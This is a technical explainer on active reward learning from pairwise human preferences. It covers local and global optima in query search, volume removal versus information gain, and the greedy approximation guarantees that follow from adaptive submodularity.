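# Local and global optima in active reward learning, and what can be guaranteed

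## How a reward is learned by asking questions, and where optima arise

Active reward learning methods estimate what a person wants by asking them questions, each chosen because the answer is likely to be informative. The system usually shows the person two possible behaviours and asks which one they prefer. From the answers it estimates a reward function, a rule that assigns higher numbers to behaviours the person likes more. It then looks for a behaviour with high reward. In passive learning, by contrast, the system uses only comparisons that someone has already collected.

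Comparisons are practical because most people can say which of two drives they liked better. Few can put a number on how good a drive was, and steering a many-jointed robot arm through a task to demonstrate it is hard. But a choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, as Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh note in *APReL*, their description of a software library for these methods, so researchers want to choose the questions well.

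Market researchers asked questions of this kind long before roboticists did. In conjoint analysis, one of their standard tools, they offer people sets of products and infer from their choices which features matter. Designers of recommender systems developed the idea as preference elicitation. In robotics, later work builds on *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* by Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017). Their system composed its own questions, as continuous motions of a car among other cars, whereas a recommender picks its questions from a catalogue. In a driving simulation, it converged on the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not compose them.

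Researchers then applied the scheme to training language models. A labeller sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and a reward model fitted to those marks guides further training. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, trace the idea to Christiano and colleagues in 2017 and its popularity to InstructGPT, a 2022 language model from OpenAI. Actively choosing which pairs to label came later, and Zhao and Jun count a 2023 paper by Mehta and colleagues among the first to formalise it.

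### From answers to a reward

Take a self-driving car. A trajectory is one complete behaviour, recorded as the sequence of states the car passes through and the actions it takes. A designer picks a few features, numbers that summarise a trajectory; Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, gives average speed and the smallest distance to another car as examples. Write Φ(ξ) for the list of features of a trajectory ξ. A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

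R(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + … + w_dΦ_d(ξ)

The designer knows the features but not the weights w, so learning the reward comes down to learning w.

A linear reward can express "faster is better" or "slower is better", but not "about 50 is best", unless the designer adds a feature for that. In a mini-golf task that Bıyık gave to a robot, the best shots under any linear reward lay near the corners of the region the robot could reach. The linear learner therefore asked only about shots at the edges, even when the person liked a target in the middle.

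A query is a set of two or more trajectories from which the person picks the best. People are not perfectly consistent, so the learner needs a choice model, an assumed probability for each answer given the reward. The common choice is the logistic model, also known as the Bradley-Terry model. For two trajectories A and B,

P(person picks A) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ)), where ψ = Φ(A) − Φ(B).

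If the two rewards are equal, either answer is equally likely. If A's reward is higher by 1, A is chosen with a probability of 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. The formula uses only the difference in features, so comparing two trajectories that share a feature value gives no information about that feature's weight.

The learner starts from a prior, which is a probability for each candidate w before any answer. After each answer, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of that answer under the candidate, then rescales the results to sum to one. This is Bayes' rule, p(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) p(w), and the result is the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next question. This form of the rule assumes that each answer depends only on w and the current query.

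To work through one update, suppose there are only two candidate rewards, each with probability one half. The "hurried" candidate has weights (0.8, 0.6) on speed and distance, and the "cautious" one has (0.6, 0.8). Drive A averages 10 metres per second and comes within 5 metres of another car; drive B averages 5 metres per second and stays at least 10 metres away. Under the hurried weights, R(A) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 11 and R(B) = 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 10. Under the cautious weights, R(A) is 10 and R(B) is 11. The answer "A" therefore has probability 0.731 under the hurried candidate and 0.269 under the cautious one.

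The person picks A. Multiplying each candidate's prior by the probability it gave "A" yields 0.5 × 0.731 = 0.3655 for hurried and 0.5 × 0.269 = 0.1345 for cautious. These sum to 0.5, and dividing by that sum gives posteriors of 0.731 and 0.269. A second "A" to an equally informative query would raise hurried to 0.881, and a third would raise it to 0.953, while a "B" to the second query would return both candidates to 0.5. If the two drives had had identical features, both candidates would have given "A" a probability of one half, and the posterior would have equalled the prior.

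In practice w ranges over a continuum. Multiplying w by a positive constant doesn't change how it ranks trajectories, so *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) restricts w to vectors of length at most one. It represents the posterior by a set of samples because the posterior has no simple formula. This kind of sampling is very hard when the reward is a neural network instead of a linear function, because the network has so many parameters. The usual alternative is to train the network by gradient descent, which gives a single best guess with no measure of its uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) gives a method for sampling neural-network rewards, so scores that need a posterior can be computed for them too.

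### Local and global optima

A curve over a line from 0 to 10 has a hill of height 3 at position 2, a valley at 5 and a hill of height 7 at position 8. A search that starts at 1 and takes only small steps uphill stops at 2, because every small step from there leads down. Position 2 is a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves on it. The global optimum, the best point in the whole set searched, is position 8, but measurements at position 2 cannot reveal that it exists.

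Some problems avoid this difficulty. If the curve has a single hill, as a concave function does, any local optimum is also global. If there are few enough options, a computer can score them all and keep the best. That option is the global optimum only among those on the list, so the best of a thousand stored drives may not be the best possible drive.

### Four searches

Active reward learning contains four searches, and each can fall short of its optimum in its own way.

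Fitting the reward means searching for the weights that best explain the answers so far. Zhao and Jun use maximum likelihood, which looks for the weights w that make the recorded answers jointly most probable. The search can get stuck on weights that explain the answers worse than others would, and every later question then builds on the wrong estimate. This cannot happen with a linear reward and the logistic model, where every local optimum is global, but it can with a neural network. The Bayesian version has a similar problem when a sampler stays in one region of the posterior and misses another. When Bıyık learned rewards from people with differing aims, he found that several sampling chains gave a more representative picture than a single chain.

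The learner chooses each query by searching for a question that scores well on an acquisition function, which estimates how useful a query will be. The two best-known acquisition functions are volume removal and information gain. If the system composes its own trajectories, it has to search over a starting state and two whole sequences of actions at once, and the score has many local optima. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes solvers for volume removal that end in "locally optimal queries". A search that gets stuck at a poor local optimum asks a lower-scoring question than it could have. The harm is usually limited, because the Bayesian update remains correct for whatever question the person answers, and the main loss is some of their time. Many systems avoid the continuous search by choosing from a pool of trajectories generated in advance, which also reduces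 computing time.

Planning the whole series of questions is harder, because a good plan is adaptive and names the next query for each possible run of earlier answers. With two-way queries and three rounds, a plan must specify seven choices: one first query, two second queries and four third ones. If 100 queries are available each time, there are 100⁷, or a hundred trillion, possible plans. Ten rounds require 1,023 choices. Finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every instance. Practical systems therefore use greedy querying, which chooses the query that scores best now without considering later ones. The series can fall short even if every question is the best one at its moment, because a lower-scoring first question might have set up a decisive second one. This is different from getting caught on a hill, as in the picture above.

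Finally, the system searches for the trajectory, or the general policy for acting, that earns the most under the learned reward. This search can get stuck even if the reward weights are exactly right. For example, suppose a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right. A planner that makes only small adjustments to its path can't switch sides, because the paths in between hit the obstacle, so if it starts on the worse side, it stays there. In language-model training, the search usually uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model step by step towards responses with higher reward.

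The searches are also nested. Scoring a query requires a posterior, so the quality of the fit affects the choice of question. In some methods, choosing a question also requires searching for a behaviour. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) show people only paths that are optimal for some candidate weights, so every candidate question requires solving two planning problems. Their search over pairs of weights is also non-convex. They sample a set of weights and compute the best path for each beforehand, which replaces a hard continuous search with a finite one.

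### What a guarantee is about

An approximation ratio is the fraction of the best achievable value that a method provably reaches. A ratio of 0.63 for a greedily chosen series of questions would mean that it achieves at least 63% of the best series' value on whatever score is used. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık and colleagues) describes the guarantee of Sadigh and colleagues as one on the volume removed, which is the drop in unnormalised probability mass over the candidate rewards. This guarantee covers the learner's beliefs but not the reward of the final drive.

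Regret measures behaviour directly. Simple regret is how far the final recommendation falls short of the best behaviour. Cumulative regret adds up the shortfalls of everything tried along the way. Simple regret suits a person judging simulated drives on a screen, because a bad drive does them little harm. Cumulative regret suits a patient trying out settings on a walking aid, because they have to walk with each one. Wilde and colleagues instead define regret as a ratio of costs, so a value of 1.1 means a path 10% more costly to the person than their best one.

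Label complexity is the number of answers needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. If answers were never wrong, ten questions that each halve the range would locate a number between 0 and 1 to within a thousandth. Noise raises the number of questions needed. Theorems define accuracy differently. Zhao and Jun require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner predict the preferred response in every pair. They object to measuring only how far the chosen response falls short of the best, because a reward model can pick the best of three responses and still misorder the other two. This objection matters when training uses the reward of every response. When only the top choice matters, ranking every pair correctly is more than is needed, and much of the effort goes into near-ties, where a mistake makes almost no difference.

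Convergence in the limit is a weaker guarantee that the estimate approaches the truth as the number of answers grows indefinitely. It rules out a method that stays stuck forever, but gives no bound on the error after, say, fifty questions. *Nested Elimination* (2023) criticises an earlier method for having only asymptotic guarantees, among other problems, and addresses this with a new method for identifying a person's favourite item from their choices.

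These differences reflect a choice of aim. Stanford's course text *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* distinguishes learning preferences accurately from making good decisions now. *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, by Drago, Mussi and Metelli, pursues a strong version of the first aim, seeking a reward that is accurate across all states and actions so that it transfers to new tasks. A method that achieves one aim does not necessarily achieve the other.

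The two drives from the worked example show why. Suppose A and B are the only drives available and the weight vector has length one. Then A is the better drive whenever the weight on speed exceeds about 0.707. Questions that establish that this weight is 0.95 rather than 0.75 provide a lot of information but don't change the decision. Confusing 0.70 with 0.72 does change it, although the loss is small because the drives are almost tied at those weights. The loss is larger when the competing behaviours differ more in their features.

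Wilde and colleagues found the same mismatch in a simulated driving task. They drew 3,000 random weight vectors and compared the error in each vector with the error in the path it produced. The weight errors were spread evenly over their range, but the path errors clustered at a few values because many different weights produced the same path. A near-optimal series of questions can therefore fail to resolve the distinction that determines the behaviour. Even when the questions do resolve it, the planner can still stop on the wrong side of the obstacle.

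## Finding one good question

A system that composes its own queries has to search over the commands that produce each trajectory. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues simulate a car that receives five pairs of steering and acceleration values and holds each pair for ten time steps. One drive is therefore described by ten numbers, and a query of two drives by twenty. Every setting of those twenty numbers is a possible query, and the learner searches for the one with the highest acquisition score.

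### Climbing towards a query

The learner first samples candidate weight vectors from the posterior, usually with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a random walk that spends more time at more probable weights. It then picks random commands for the two drives, simulates both, computes their features and calculates the probability of each answer under each sampled weight vector. The acquisition function turns these probabilities into a score.

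The learner then calculates how the score would change if each of the twenty numbers moved slightly, shifts them all to raise the score, and repeats until no small shift helps. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) proposes a quasi-Newton method, which estimates the score's curvature from how its slope changes from step to step and uses that estimate to choose better steps.

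The climb ends at a local optimum, and the simplest remedy is to repeat it from other starting points. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), Katz and colleagues solve their query-selection problem from ten random starting points and show the person the best result. If one start in five leads to the best query, all ten starts miss it about 11% of the time. If only one in a hundred does, they all miss it about 90% of the time. The designer rarely knows what fraction of starts lead to the best query.

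Another remedy is simulated annealing, which proposes random changes to the query. It always accepts a change that raises the score. It sometimes accepts one that lowers the score, but less often as a parameter called the temperature falls over time. Under the common rule, a change that lowers the score by 0.05 has a 61% chance of being accepted at a temperature of 0.1 and less than a 1% chance at 0.01. The search can therefore leave a local optimum early on, and later it settles near one. Bıyık used annealing in his work on people with differing aims. Cooling slowly enough to make finding the global optimum nearly certain usually takes too long to be practical.

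The time it takes to find a question matters because a person is waiting for it. In one of the user studies in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), participants waited about 45 seconds for each query, or about 11 minutes over the study's 15 queries, and several complained.

### Scoring a whole pool

Choosing from a finite pool of queries removes the need for local search. For its main experiments, *Asking Easy Questions* generated 500,000 queries with random commands, stored their features, and scored every query to choose each question. The highest-scoring query is the pool's global optimum, at least for the sampled rewards.

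But the pool may cover little of what the car can do. Trying just two settings for each of the twenty numbers, in every combination, would take about a million queries, and the pool has 500,000. This count somewhat understates the pool's coverage, because the score depends only on how the two drives differ in four features, and many different commands produce similar differences. I worry more that the pool may contain no good question about overtaking, because a car that changes its steering at random every ten steps will probably seldom complete a clean overtaking manoeuvre.

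 Katz and colleagues avoid this weakness by building each option as the best trajectory for some candidate reward, which keeps the options realistic.

*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) directly compares the two approaches. The task was to tune the gains of a wheeled robot's controller, the numbers that set how strongly it corrects its course. Continuous search performed best in every experiment. Picking the best candidate from a sampled pool came close in some experiments and consistently beat composing queries at random. So a pool is sometimes enough, but the designer can't determine when from its scores alone.

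Continuous search can also be narrow. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) tries both approaches on model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead. Its continuous method generates new pairs of trajectories from the controller learned so far, and the paper leaves adding an exploration term to future work. Without that term, the search may return little more than variations on the current estimate.

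### Volume removal and its useless optimum

Either kind of search can only be as good as the score it maximises. Volume removal measures how much probability an answer removes. Before the question, the probabilities of the candidate rewards sum to 1. The Bayesian update for answer q multiplies each candidate's probability by P(q | w), the probability of that answer under the candidate's weights w. Before rescaling, the total left is p̄(q), the average of P(q | w) over the posterior from before the question, so the answer has removed 1 − p̄(q).

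The same average p̄(q) is also the learner's current probability that the person will give answer q. Weighting each removal by the probability of its answer gives the expected volume removed:

V(Q) = Σ p̄(q) (1 − p̄(q)) = 1 − Σ p̄(q)²

The sums run over the possible answers, and the second form follows because the averages add up to 1. With two options, the score is 2p̄(1 − p̄), which is highest when the learner considers both answers equally likely. Bıyık gives another form for this case, which maximises the amount removed by whichever answer removes less. This amount is the smaller of p̄ and 1 − p̄. Both scores rise as p̄ gets closer to one half, so they rank queries in the same order.

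With K options, the K averages add up to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when each average equals 1/K. That sum is K × 1/K² = 1/K, so V(Q) is at most 1 − 1/K, which is 0.5 for two options and 0.75 for four.

If all K options are the same trajectory, the person picks each with probability 1/K whatever their reward, so every average is 1/K and the score reaches its maximum, as Bıyık and colleagues proved in 2019. Yet the person's answer is worthless, because it leaves the posterior unchanged. Volume removal measures the probability lost before rescaling, but rescaling restores all of it.

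(The published proof squares each probability before averaging over rewards, whereas the formula the authors compute averages first. Identical options reach the bound in either order, so the theorem stands. The scores for other queries do depend on the order, and those below average first.)

Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the imperfect search, writing that the method works "not despite the non-convexity of the optimization problem, but because of it". A perfect search could return the same drive twice, but a climb from a random start tends to stop at a local optimum where the two drives differ, and the learner can learn from the answer to that query.

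However, identical options share the top score with many other queries. Any query with evenly balanced averages ties with them, however informative it is, so a perfect search might also return an excellent question, though volume removal doesn't favour it over the others. The 2019 theorem calls identical options "the global solution", which Bıyık and colleagues changed to "a global solution" in the 2020 article.

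At the start of learning, every pair of drives can be tied. Suppose the prior is uniform over weight vectors of length at most one. Each vector w then has an equally likely opposite, −w. If w gives option A a probability of 0.8, −w gives it 0.2, and the two probabilities average to 0.5 in the same way for every pair.

In practice the learner averages over a finite sample of weights, so the balance is slightly off, though less so when the options are alike. With 100 independent samples, a query that splits the candidates cleanly loses about 0.005 of its score on average, while one whose answer probabilities all lie between 0.49 and 0.51 loses at most about 0.000002. Sampling error alone therefore makes the learner favour near-identical options. Bıyık and colleagues' paper on the APReL library describes the volume-removal problem as ill-posed, which seems fair.

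### Information gain

Information gain measures how much the learner expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about the reward. Entropy is the measure of uncertainty: for probabilities p it is H = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a certain outcome has 0, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47. The expected fall in the entropy of the posterior equals

I(Q) = H(p̄) − average over w of H(P(· | Q, w))

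The first term is the learner's uncertainty about which answer will come. The second is the person's own uncertainty, or how unpredictable their answer would be even to someone who knew their reward. A query scores well if the learner can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently. The calculation uses the same answer probabilities as volume removal and takes about as much computing.

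Suppose half the posterior probability lies on rewards of type 1 and half on rewards of type 2. The table compares three queries: one that offers two identical options, one whose answer always matches the person's type, and one whose answer matches it 90% of the time.

| Query | P(A), type 1 | P(A), type 2 | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical options | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
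| Clean split | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 90% split | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.53 bits |

The average probability of A is 0.5 in each row, so volume removal scores every query 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. The learner's uncertainty is also 1 bit in each row. The person's uncertainty is 1 bit for identical options, 0 for the clean split and 0.47 for the 90% split. Subtracting this from the learner's uncertainty gives the last column. Under the logistic model, a 90% split requires a reward difference of about 2.2. In the earlier worked example, drives A and B differed by only 1 under both the hurried and the cautious reward, so that query yields 0.16 bits.

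Bıyık and colleagues illustrate the problem with a household robot that must learn how fast to move. If the person's ideal speed could lie anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, volume removal may lead the robot to offer a choice between 4.9 and 5.1. This splits the range in half, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart. A choice between 2 and 8 splits the range just as evenly. Suppose the reward drops by 1 for every metre per second away from the ideal. The narrow pair then yields about 0.007 bits of information and the wide pair about 0.76, although volume removal scores both at 0.5.

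Identical options now have the lowest possible score, zero, but the search is still non-convex. The queries (A, B) and (B, A) have the same score, and averaging their commands number by number gives two identical drives, which score zero. The score therefore drops between any good query and its swapped version, whereas a concave function would be at least as high at the midpoint as at the two ends.

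Those two maxima do no harm because they are the same question. The simulator creates the local maxima that cause trouble. Features such as the distance to another car depend on the commands in a complicated way, so a query about passing on the left and one about passing on the right may each be a local maximum. Gradient ascent therefore still needs restarts, and it must not start from two identical options, because the gradient there is zero.

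### Does the better score lead to better learning?

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores on four simulated tasks: the car, a robot that tosses an object towards baskets, a Fetch robot arm that reaches past obstacles, and an abstract linear system. For each task they drew 100 random weight vectors to represent people, and simulated their answers with the logistic model. They measured progress by alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the true weights and the learner's samples, which is 1 when every sample points in the same direction as the true weights.

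Information gain led to faster learning than volume removal on all four tasks. The simulated people also gave fewer wrong answers, especially to early questions, where a wrong answer means choosing the option that was worse under their own reward. Random questions led to only slightly more wrong answers than information gain did, so much of information gain's advantage on this measure reflects how hard the volume-removal questions were. The simulated people followed exactly the choice model that the learner assumed, so the results don't show how well either score works when that model is wrong.

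Allowing the answer "About Equal" helped volume removal. Under the paper's settings, a person shown identical options gives this answer with probability 0.46 and picks each option with probability 0.27. Volume removal then scores the query at 0.64, just below the limit of 0.67 for three possible answers. Identical options are therefore no longer optimal, but they still score highly, and information gain performed better than volume removal in all four tasks. Discarding the "About Equal" answers slowed learning on every task except the linear system, where the difference was very small.

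These runs all used the pool. A second comparison used continuous search on every task except Fetch, whose 19 successive commands made the search too slow, and information gain again performed better. Neither experiment directly tests the paper's claim that local optima make volume removal work in practice. The claim is a plausible explanation that follows from the theorem, but testing it would require comparing a weak search with a strong one on the same score, which the paper doesn't do.

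The user study had 15 participants for the car and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. Each participant answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. They rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and the difference was significant for the car (p < 0.05) and the tossing robot (p < 0.005).

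On the car and tossing tasks, participants then compared two final trajectories, one optimised for each learned reward, and significantly preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). This result matters most because it concerns behaviour and not just the questions. However, the groups were small, and participants had ranked the features beforehand to help them answer consistently, which people using a robot at home would not normally do. Easy questions may also leave people thinking the robot has learned less than it has, according to later work by Habibian and colleagues that Bıyık and colleagues cite in the 2020 article.

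### When to stop asking

Because information gain is measured in bits, a designer can weigh it against the cost of asking. *Asking Easy Questions* gives each query a cost c(Q), which might represent the person's time, and the learner looks for the query with the highest net value, I(Q) − c(Q). The learner asks that query if its net value is zero or more, and stops if it is negative.

Bıyık and colleagues present a proof, based on diminishing returns, that this rule is optimal. If the learner fixes a list of questions in advance, a later question on the list brings, on average, no more information after the earlier answers than it would bring now. So if even the best question has a negative net value now, the whole list must also have a negative net value on average.

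The rule depends on finding the global optimum of the net value. Suppose a question must yield more than 0.1 bits to have positive net value, and a climb ends at a query that yields 0.08. The learner stops, although a query on another hill would yield 0.3. A poor search can only make the learner stop too early, because finding one query with positive net value is enough to justify going on, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. It therefore makes sense to run many more restarts before stopping than before asking. Sometimes no search is needed. If every two-option query must yield more than 1 bit to be worthwhile, none is, because 1 bit is the most such a query can yield.

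With a pool, the learner can check every query, so the rule is exact for the pool, though it may stop while a better question exists outside it. When the rule was tested in this setting, the cost level was chosen using 100 simulated people so that questioning would end about when alignment levelled off, and was then tried on 100 others. The learner stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. This shows that a cost level can carry over to similar simulated people, but the test didn't measure how many bits a minute of a real person's time is worth or try the rule with a local search.

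The proof also has a gap that no search method can fix. The proof covers only lists of questions fixed in advance, but a learner can choose its next question after hearing an answer, and that answer can make another question more valuable. The 2020 article acknowledges that information gain lacks the adaptive form of diminishing returns, yet keeps the stopping theorem.

This rule can make the learner stop too early. Suppose four rewards, a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂, are equally likely. One question separates the a's from the b's, yielding 1 bit at a cost of 1.1. A second separates a₁ from a₂, but anyone with a b reward answers it by coin flip, so it initially yields only 0.5 bits, at a cost of 0.7. A third separates b₁ from b₂ in the same way, with the same yield and cost. Each question has a negative net value at the start, so a learner following the rule asks nothing. But if the learner first asks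 whether the reward is an a or a b, and then asks the question that separates the two remaining rewards, it gains 2 bits at a total cost of 1.8.

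## What is guaranteed when questions are asked greedily

A learner that plans ten questions ahead has to prepare for every possible sequence of answers, and there are far too many plans to search. Shortcuts are not reliable in general either. Suppose a prize lies in one of 1,024 boxes, and at each turn the learner can open a box or ask for one of the ten binary digits of the right box's number. Asking for all ten digits and then opening one box always finds the prize. But a digit has no immediate value to a greedy learner that values only the prize, so it opens boxes instead, and after eleven turns it has found the prize about 1% of the time.

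*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) uses more elaborate treasure hunts to prove that cleverer methods fail too. Under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no fast algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/n of the best plan's value on every such problem, where n is the number of items to choose from. A useful guarantee therefore needs some restriction on how questions combine. In the box problem, opening a given box succeeds with probability 1/1,024 at first, but with probability 1/2 once the learner knows nine digits that match it. The paper's restriction rules out this kind of increase.

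### Diminishing returns after every answer

Let h be the history of questions asked so far and their answers, and let f be the benefit collected, such as the volume removed. Let Δ(Q | h) be the expected increase in f from asking question Q next, averaged over its possible answers given h.

The benefit f is adaptive monotone if Δ(Q | h) ≥ 0 for every history that can occur, so that asking never hurts on average. It is adaptive submodular if

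Δ(Q | h) ≥ Δ(Q | h′) whenever h′ contains everything in h, with or without further answers.

The inequality means that a query's expected benefit never grows as answers come in. It must hold after every possible sequence of answers, including unlikely ones.

Adaptive submodularity also depends on the prior, as a small example from Golovin and Krause shows. The items are either all on or all off, with equal probability, and f counts the chosen items that are on. In either world, each new item adds the same amount however many came before it. But the learner doesn't know which world it is in, so the first item has an expected benefit of 0.5. If that item turns out to be on, the expected benefit of the next rises to 1, which violates adaptive submodularity.

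Volume removal passes the test. Let M be the probability mass left over all candidate rewards when the learner multiplies in the answers without rescaling. For a new two-way query, let a be the mass that would remain after answer A and b the mass after answer B, so that a + b = M. Answer A has probability a/M and removes b, while answer B has probability b/M and removes a. The expected removal is

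Δ = (a/M)·b + (b/M)·a = 2ab / (a + b)

Every further answer multiplies each candidate's mass by a probability, so a, b and 2ab/(a + b) never increase. That expression is also never negative, so volume removal is adaptive monotone as well. Golovin and Krause prove this for answers without noise, and the same algebra works for noisy answers if each depends only on the reward and the query.

The probability p̄ of answer A is a/M, so the expected removal is M × 2p̄(1 − p̄), the volume-removal score multiplied by the remaining mass. M is the same for every query at a given moment, so the query with the highest score is the greedy choice.

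Because the remaining mass shrinks as questions are answered, a question can remove less volume when it is asked later, even if it gives more information. In the earlier example with four equally likely rewards a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂, one question separates a₁ from a₂, while a person with a b reward answers it by flipping a coin. If the learner asks this question first, it removes 0.5 of the volume on average. If the learner asks it after the person has revealed an a reward, it removes only 0.25, because half the mass has already been removed, but its information gain rises from 0.5 bits to 1 bit.

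### From one step to the whole series

Let OPT be the expected benefit of the best plan with k questions. Suppose the greedy learner has asked some questions and its expected benefit is still below OPT. If it then ran the best plan from the beginning, all the questions together would have an expected benefit of at least OPT, by adaptive monotonicity. The plan would therefore add, on average, at least the difference between OPT and the learner's current expected benefit.

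But the plan has only k questions. By adaptive submodularity, each would add no more on average when its turn came than if it were asked now, and none would add more now than the greedy choice. So each greedy question closes at least 1/k of the shortfall on average.

After m questions, the remaining shortfall is at most (1 − 1/k)^m × OPT, which is no more than e^(−m/k) × OPT. This gives the guarantee:

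greedy value after m questions ≥ (1 − e^(−m/k)) × value of the best k-question plan

A greedy learner achieves at least 63% of the value of the best 10-question plan after 10 questions, 86% after 20 and 95% after 30. So if more questions are easy to ask, the learner can make up for not planning ahead by asking them. With equal numbers of questions, no fast algorithm can guarantee more than 63% on every problem with this structure unless P = NP. Uriel Feige proved this limit in 1998 for problems with no uncertainty.

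Adaptive submodularity can also reduce computation. Because a query's benefit never grows, its old value is an upper limit on its new one. A learner with a pool of queries can first recompute the value of the query that previously ranked highest. If it still exceeds the old values of all the others, the learner can ask that query without rescoring the rest. Golovin and Krause tested this shortcut on choosing which sensors to read. It made the computation about 3.5 to 7 times faster with 46 temperature sensors and 30 to 38 times faster with 357 traffic sensors.

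Volume removal would probably benefit less. The answer to an evenly balanced query halves the remaining mass, which also halves the value of any query whose balance hasn't changed. Many old values are then far too high, so the learner can rule out fewer queries without rescoring them.

### The volume-removal theorem

In her doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) applies this result to the system that composes driving questions. Under her theorem, greedy querying that asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best adaptive strategy removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume. This is the inequality above with m = k ln(1/ε). Guaranteeing 95% of the best strategy's volume takes about 3 times as many questions, and guaranteeing 99% takes about 4.6 times as many.

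The theorem does not account for three sources of error in the implemented system: sampling, an approximation of the noise model, and the search for each query. Sadigh writes that "one cannot generally make any strict claims" about the convergence of the algorithm itself.

The learner estimates volume from a finite set of sampled weights, which introduces sampling error. Golovin and Krause give a version of the bound that allows for this error. If the gain from every chosen question is within a fixed amount of the best available gain, the guaranteed value drops by at most that amount times the number of questions. An error of 0.001 per question over 30 questions lowers the guarantee by at most 0.03 of the volume. More samples reduce the error, and Sadigh notes that fast sampling algorithms exist for this posterior because its logarithm is concave.

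To speed up sampling, Sadigh also replaces the logistic probability of an answer with a simpler factor. The factor is 1 for a candidate reward that agrees with the answer and exp(−d) for one that disagrees by a reward difference of d. At a difference of 1, a disagreeing candidate keeps 0.37 of its mass instead of 0.27. Every agreeing candidate keeps all of its mass, whereas under the logistic model agreeing candidates lose more mass when their preference is slight.

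With this replacement, the factors for the two possible answers add up to more than 1, so a + b no longer equals M and the derivation above fails. A query comparing two identical drives has a factor of 1 for either answer, so it removes no volume. If the learner also used the replacement to score queries, it would avoid this query, which is useless but maximises the exact volume-removal score.

The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the best query at every step, but a non-convex search is not guaranteed to find it. Even a learner that always finds the best query may learn little, as Sadigh points out, because the available queries may all be poor. The theorem compares the learner only with the best strategy that uses those same queries.

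*Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (2019) uses the same proof for a method that learns which path a person wants a robot to take. The method tracks belief over paths instead of weight vectors, and its objective is again the loss of unnormalised probability. The 63% guarantee applies when the learner may choose both paths in a comparison, but the paper's proof doesn't cover the case where one of them has to be the robot's current path.

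### Asking several questions at once

Choosing questions in batches saves the person from waiting before each one, but the learner can't use the answers within a batch to choose the rest of it. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* proves a theorem for greedy methods that ask questions in batches of b. They remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy after asking b ln(1/ε) times as many questions. With b = 10, the guarantee of removing 95% as much volume as the best ten-question strategy requires about 300 questions, compared with 30 when the learner asks one at a time. The theorem does not account for the same errors, or for the error from scoring a finite sample of queries instead of the continuous space.

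The guarantee covers two ways of choosing a batch of b queries. The first takes the b highest-scoring queries. The second, successive elimination, starts from a larger set of high-scoring queries (200 in the paper's experiments) and repeatedly drops the lower-scoring of the two most similar queries until b are left. Both methods always keep the highest-scoring query, so every batch includes at least one full greedy step. The proof assumes that the other b − 1 queries remove nothing.

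The bound is pessimistic because its proof does not count the volume that the extra questions remove. If one question tests the weight on speed and another tests the weight on distance, both answers remove volume. Yet the bound is the same for ten varied questions as for ten near-copies of one.

Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019) warn in *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* that choosing the individually most informative items leads to highly suboptimal batches, despite the known bounds, because those items share so much information. Their method uses a probability distribution that favours sets of dissimilar items. It significantly outperformed four earlier batch methods on four robotics tasks, in all but one comparison.

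Some loss from batching is unavoidable, though. *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni, 2019) shows that with fixed batches of size r, the guarantee can be worse by a factor of about r/log² r in the worst case than when items are chosen one at a time. This result covers adaptive submodular problems in general, so driving questions may be easier. The paper's method varies the batch size and comes close to the 63% guarantee in a number of rounds that grows only with log n × log k, where n is the number of available items. This helps someone collecting thousands of labels but offers little to someone asking ten questions.

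### When the search for a question stops early

The guarantee weakens in a predictable way if the learner always finds a reasonably good query. Suppose the expected benefit of every query it asks is at least a fraction β of the best available. Each question then closes at least β/k of the shortfall instead of 1/k, and the guarantee becomes

greedy value after m questions ≥ (1 − e^(−βm/k)) × value of the best k-question plan

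With β = 0.5 and m = k, this is 39% instead of 63%. Asking twice as many questions restores the 63%, and with β = 0.1 it takes ten times as many.

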